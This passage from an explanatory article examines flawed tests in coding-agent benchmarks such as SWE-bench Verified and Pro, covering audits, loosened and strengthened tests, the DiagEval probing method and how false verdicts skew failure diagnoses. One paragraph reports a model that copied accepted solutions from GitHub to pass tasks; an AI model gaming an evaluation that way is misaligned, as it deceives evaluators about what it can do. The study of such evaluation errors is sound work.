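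The audits differ most in how often they found tests too lenient. Dan and colleagues named leniency as the main defect in 34 tasks, or 5%. It was the most common choice among OpenAI's engineers for 9.4% of tasks, and among its agents for 4.1%. A reviewer can always think of another case that a test ought to cover, so there is no obvious point at which a test becomes too lenient. It is easier to settle whether a test is too strict, because a reviewer can point to a correct program that fails it.

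Datacurve measured both kinds of error, though it had an obvious interest in the result because it has a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that a model judge assessed three attempts by each of ten agents on 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. It is unclear whether the percentages are shares of all verdicts or, for false rejections, only of the correct solutions and, for false acceptances, only of the wrong ones. If half of 100 patches were correct, a 24% false rejection rate would mean 24 false failures on the first reading and 12 on the second.

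Agents can also get false passes by looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied accepted solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

### Loosening and tightening the same tests

Most of these audits rely on someone's reading of a task. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, also ran loosened tests to see which failed patches would pass. Two model judges first looked for details that the tests required but the task did not specify, and flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro.

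In one flagged task, a date field in Django, a framework for building websites, crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The only fix requested in the bug report was to stop the crash, but the test required the exact text "0-0-0". The field already returned other invalid dates as entered, and a patch that did the same here would stop the crash but fail the test.

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two judges, then loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu used the loosened tests to regrade 2,186 patches by 30 leading systems. All of these patches had originally failed tests of the requested fix without breaking anything else, and 61% now passed. If all the passing patches were correct, each system's score would rise by between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks.

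They probably weren't all correct, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the looser tests had created false passes. The 61% is best read as an upper limit.

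That figure still seems far from METR's one issue in 27. METR's sample was small and came from only three projects, but the strength of the agents also affects the comparison. The leading systems have already solved most of the fair tasks, so faulty tests account for more of their remaining failures. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved.

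*SWE-ABS* (2026) made the opposite change to the same benchmark. Its stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed (2,184 of 11,041), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the new tests may themselves be too strict. Together, the two experiments suggest that a score can be roughly right because opposite errors cancel out. These errors don't cancel in a failure diagnosis, because false failures add correct runs to the analysis and false passes leave out runs that failed.

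*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit in which reviewers need firmer evidence before calling a test too strict. A coding agent must write an alternative fix, similar to the equivalent programs in SWE-Clar, that follows the task description but differs from the accepted fix in the disputed detail. If the tests reject the alternative, reviewers have a specific program to discuss.

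### DiagEval: testing the tester

An evaluator that is itself an agent can make mistakes that you can't find by reading the tests. Some benchmarks check a web application by having an agent click through it like a user. If a button seems to do nothing, the application may be broken, or the agent may have clicked in the wrong place or failed to scroll down to the result.

*DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A feature works if at least one route through the application reaches the right result, so one success proves that it works, while a failed attempt rules out only the route the tester tried.

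DiagEval starts when the tester returns a failed verdict. A language model reads the trajectory, suggests what went wrong and picks a step from which to resume. It then proposes five further checks, called probes, and the tester carries out up to three of them. There are three types:

- try another route to the same goal, such as a menu instead of a button
- reveal more of the page by scrolling or opening menus
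- repeat the action to see whether the failure recurs

In one example, the tester couldn't upvote a post from a site's home page, and it failed the same way when it started again. A probe then directed it to look elsewhere, and the vote count rose from 1,500 to 1,501.

If a probe succeeds, DiagEval changes the verdict to a pass and stops. If it fails, DiagEval raises a score p, which represents how strongly the evidence points to a fault in the application:

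new p = p / (p + (1 − p)γ)

The score p starts at 0.5, and DiagEval confirms the failure once p reaches 0.7. The value of γ is 0.6 for another route, 0.5 for a wider view and 0.4 for a repetition. A failed attempt at another route raises p to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63, so the probing continues. A failed repetition raises p to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71, so the probing ends. Stopping after one failed repetition seems hasty, because a tester that misreads a page once may well misread it again. Hong and colleagues set these values by hand and say that p isn't a true probability.

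### What the extra probing gained and lost

The main test used 429 cases from RealDevBench with known correct verdicts. The counts of wrongly passed cases follow from the published accuracy figures.

| | First verdict | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working features wrongly failed | 132 | 70 | 50 |
| Faulty features correctly failed | 73 | 69 | 62 |
| Faulty features wrongly passed | 18 | 22 | 29 |
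| Accuracy | 65.0% | 78.6% | 81.6% |
| Cost per case | $0.112 | $0.183 | $0.234 |

Before any probing, 132 of the 205 "failed" verdicts (64%) were wrong, so a breakdown of their causes would have reflected the tester's errors more than faults in the software.

Two rounds of probing recovered 82 wrongly failed cases but reversed 11 correct failures, so accuracy rose while the share of faulty features that the tester caught fell from 80% to 68%. Most of the gain came from the first round, which recovered 62 cases and reversed four correct failures. The second recovered 20 and reversed seven. A team that mainly wants to catch faults before release might stop after one round.

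The gain also depends on how many features work, which in RealDevBench is 79%. If the rates of recovery and wrongful reversal stayed the same, two rounds would lower accuracy once correct failure verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by more than about four to one. Correct failure verdicts were more common than wrong ones on a second benchmark, WebDevJudge-Unit. DiagEval recovered 68 cases and lost 26 on that benchmark, and accuracy rose by 8.4 points, half as much as on RealDevBench.

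Running the tester again also helps. On RealDevBench, two fresh attempts recovered 61 of the 132 wrongly failed cases, almost as many as one round of DiagEval, which can include three probes. DiagEval's advantage was clearer on WebDevJudge-Unit, where it recovered 52 cases and the reruns recovered 32. Hong and colleagues compared the two methods only on wrongly failed cases, so their results don't show how many correct fail verdicts a rerun would overturn.

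### How false verdicts distort a diagnosis

Suppose an agent attempts 100 software tasks and fails the tests on 40. A judge labels each failure by checking whether the agent understood the requirement. If it did, the judge concludes that the code must be wrong. The judge finds 12 missed requirements and 28 implementation errors.

An audit then shows that 16 of the 28 programs were correct and the tests too strict. It also finds ten programs that passed although the agent had missed a requirement, because the tests never checked it. The true state of the 100 tasks is:

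| | Missed requirement | Implementation error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 12 | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Passed the tests | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 66 | 100 |

The pass rate should have been 66% instead of 60%, an error that many readers would tolerate. The diagnosis is much further out:

implementation errors as reported: 28/40 = 70%

without the false failures: 12/24 = 50%

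with the false passes added: 12/34 = 35%

A developer who trusted the first figure would work on the agent's coding, when missed requirements were almost twice as common.

False failures can look like missed requirements as well as coding mistakes. A judge that compares each run with the accepted patch, as SWE-RPG's does, might label a false failure a missed requirement because the agent never worked out the detail in the strict test. The same 16 tasks would then make missed requirements appear to account for 70% of the failures. To avoid both errors, the judge needs a label for faults in the test, such as the one Dan and colleagues used. SWE-Interact has a similar label for requirements that the simulated user never revealed.

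The distortion grows as the agent improves. If its developers halve both kinds of real error, 12 real failures remain alongside the same 16 false ones. The judge labels 6 failures as missed requirements and 22 as implementation errors, so the apparent share of implementation errors rises from 70% to 79%, even though the agent makes half as many as before.
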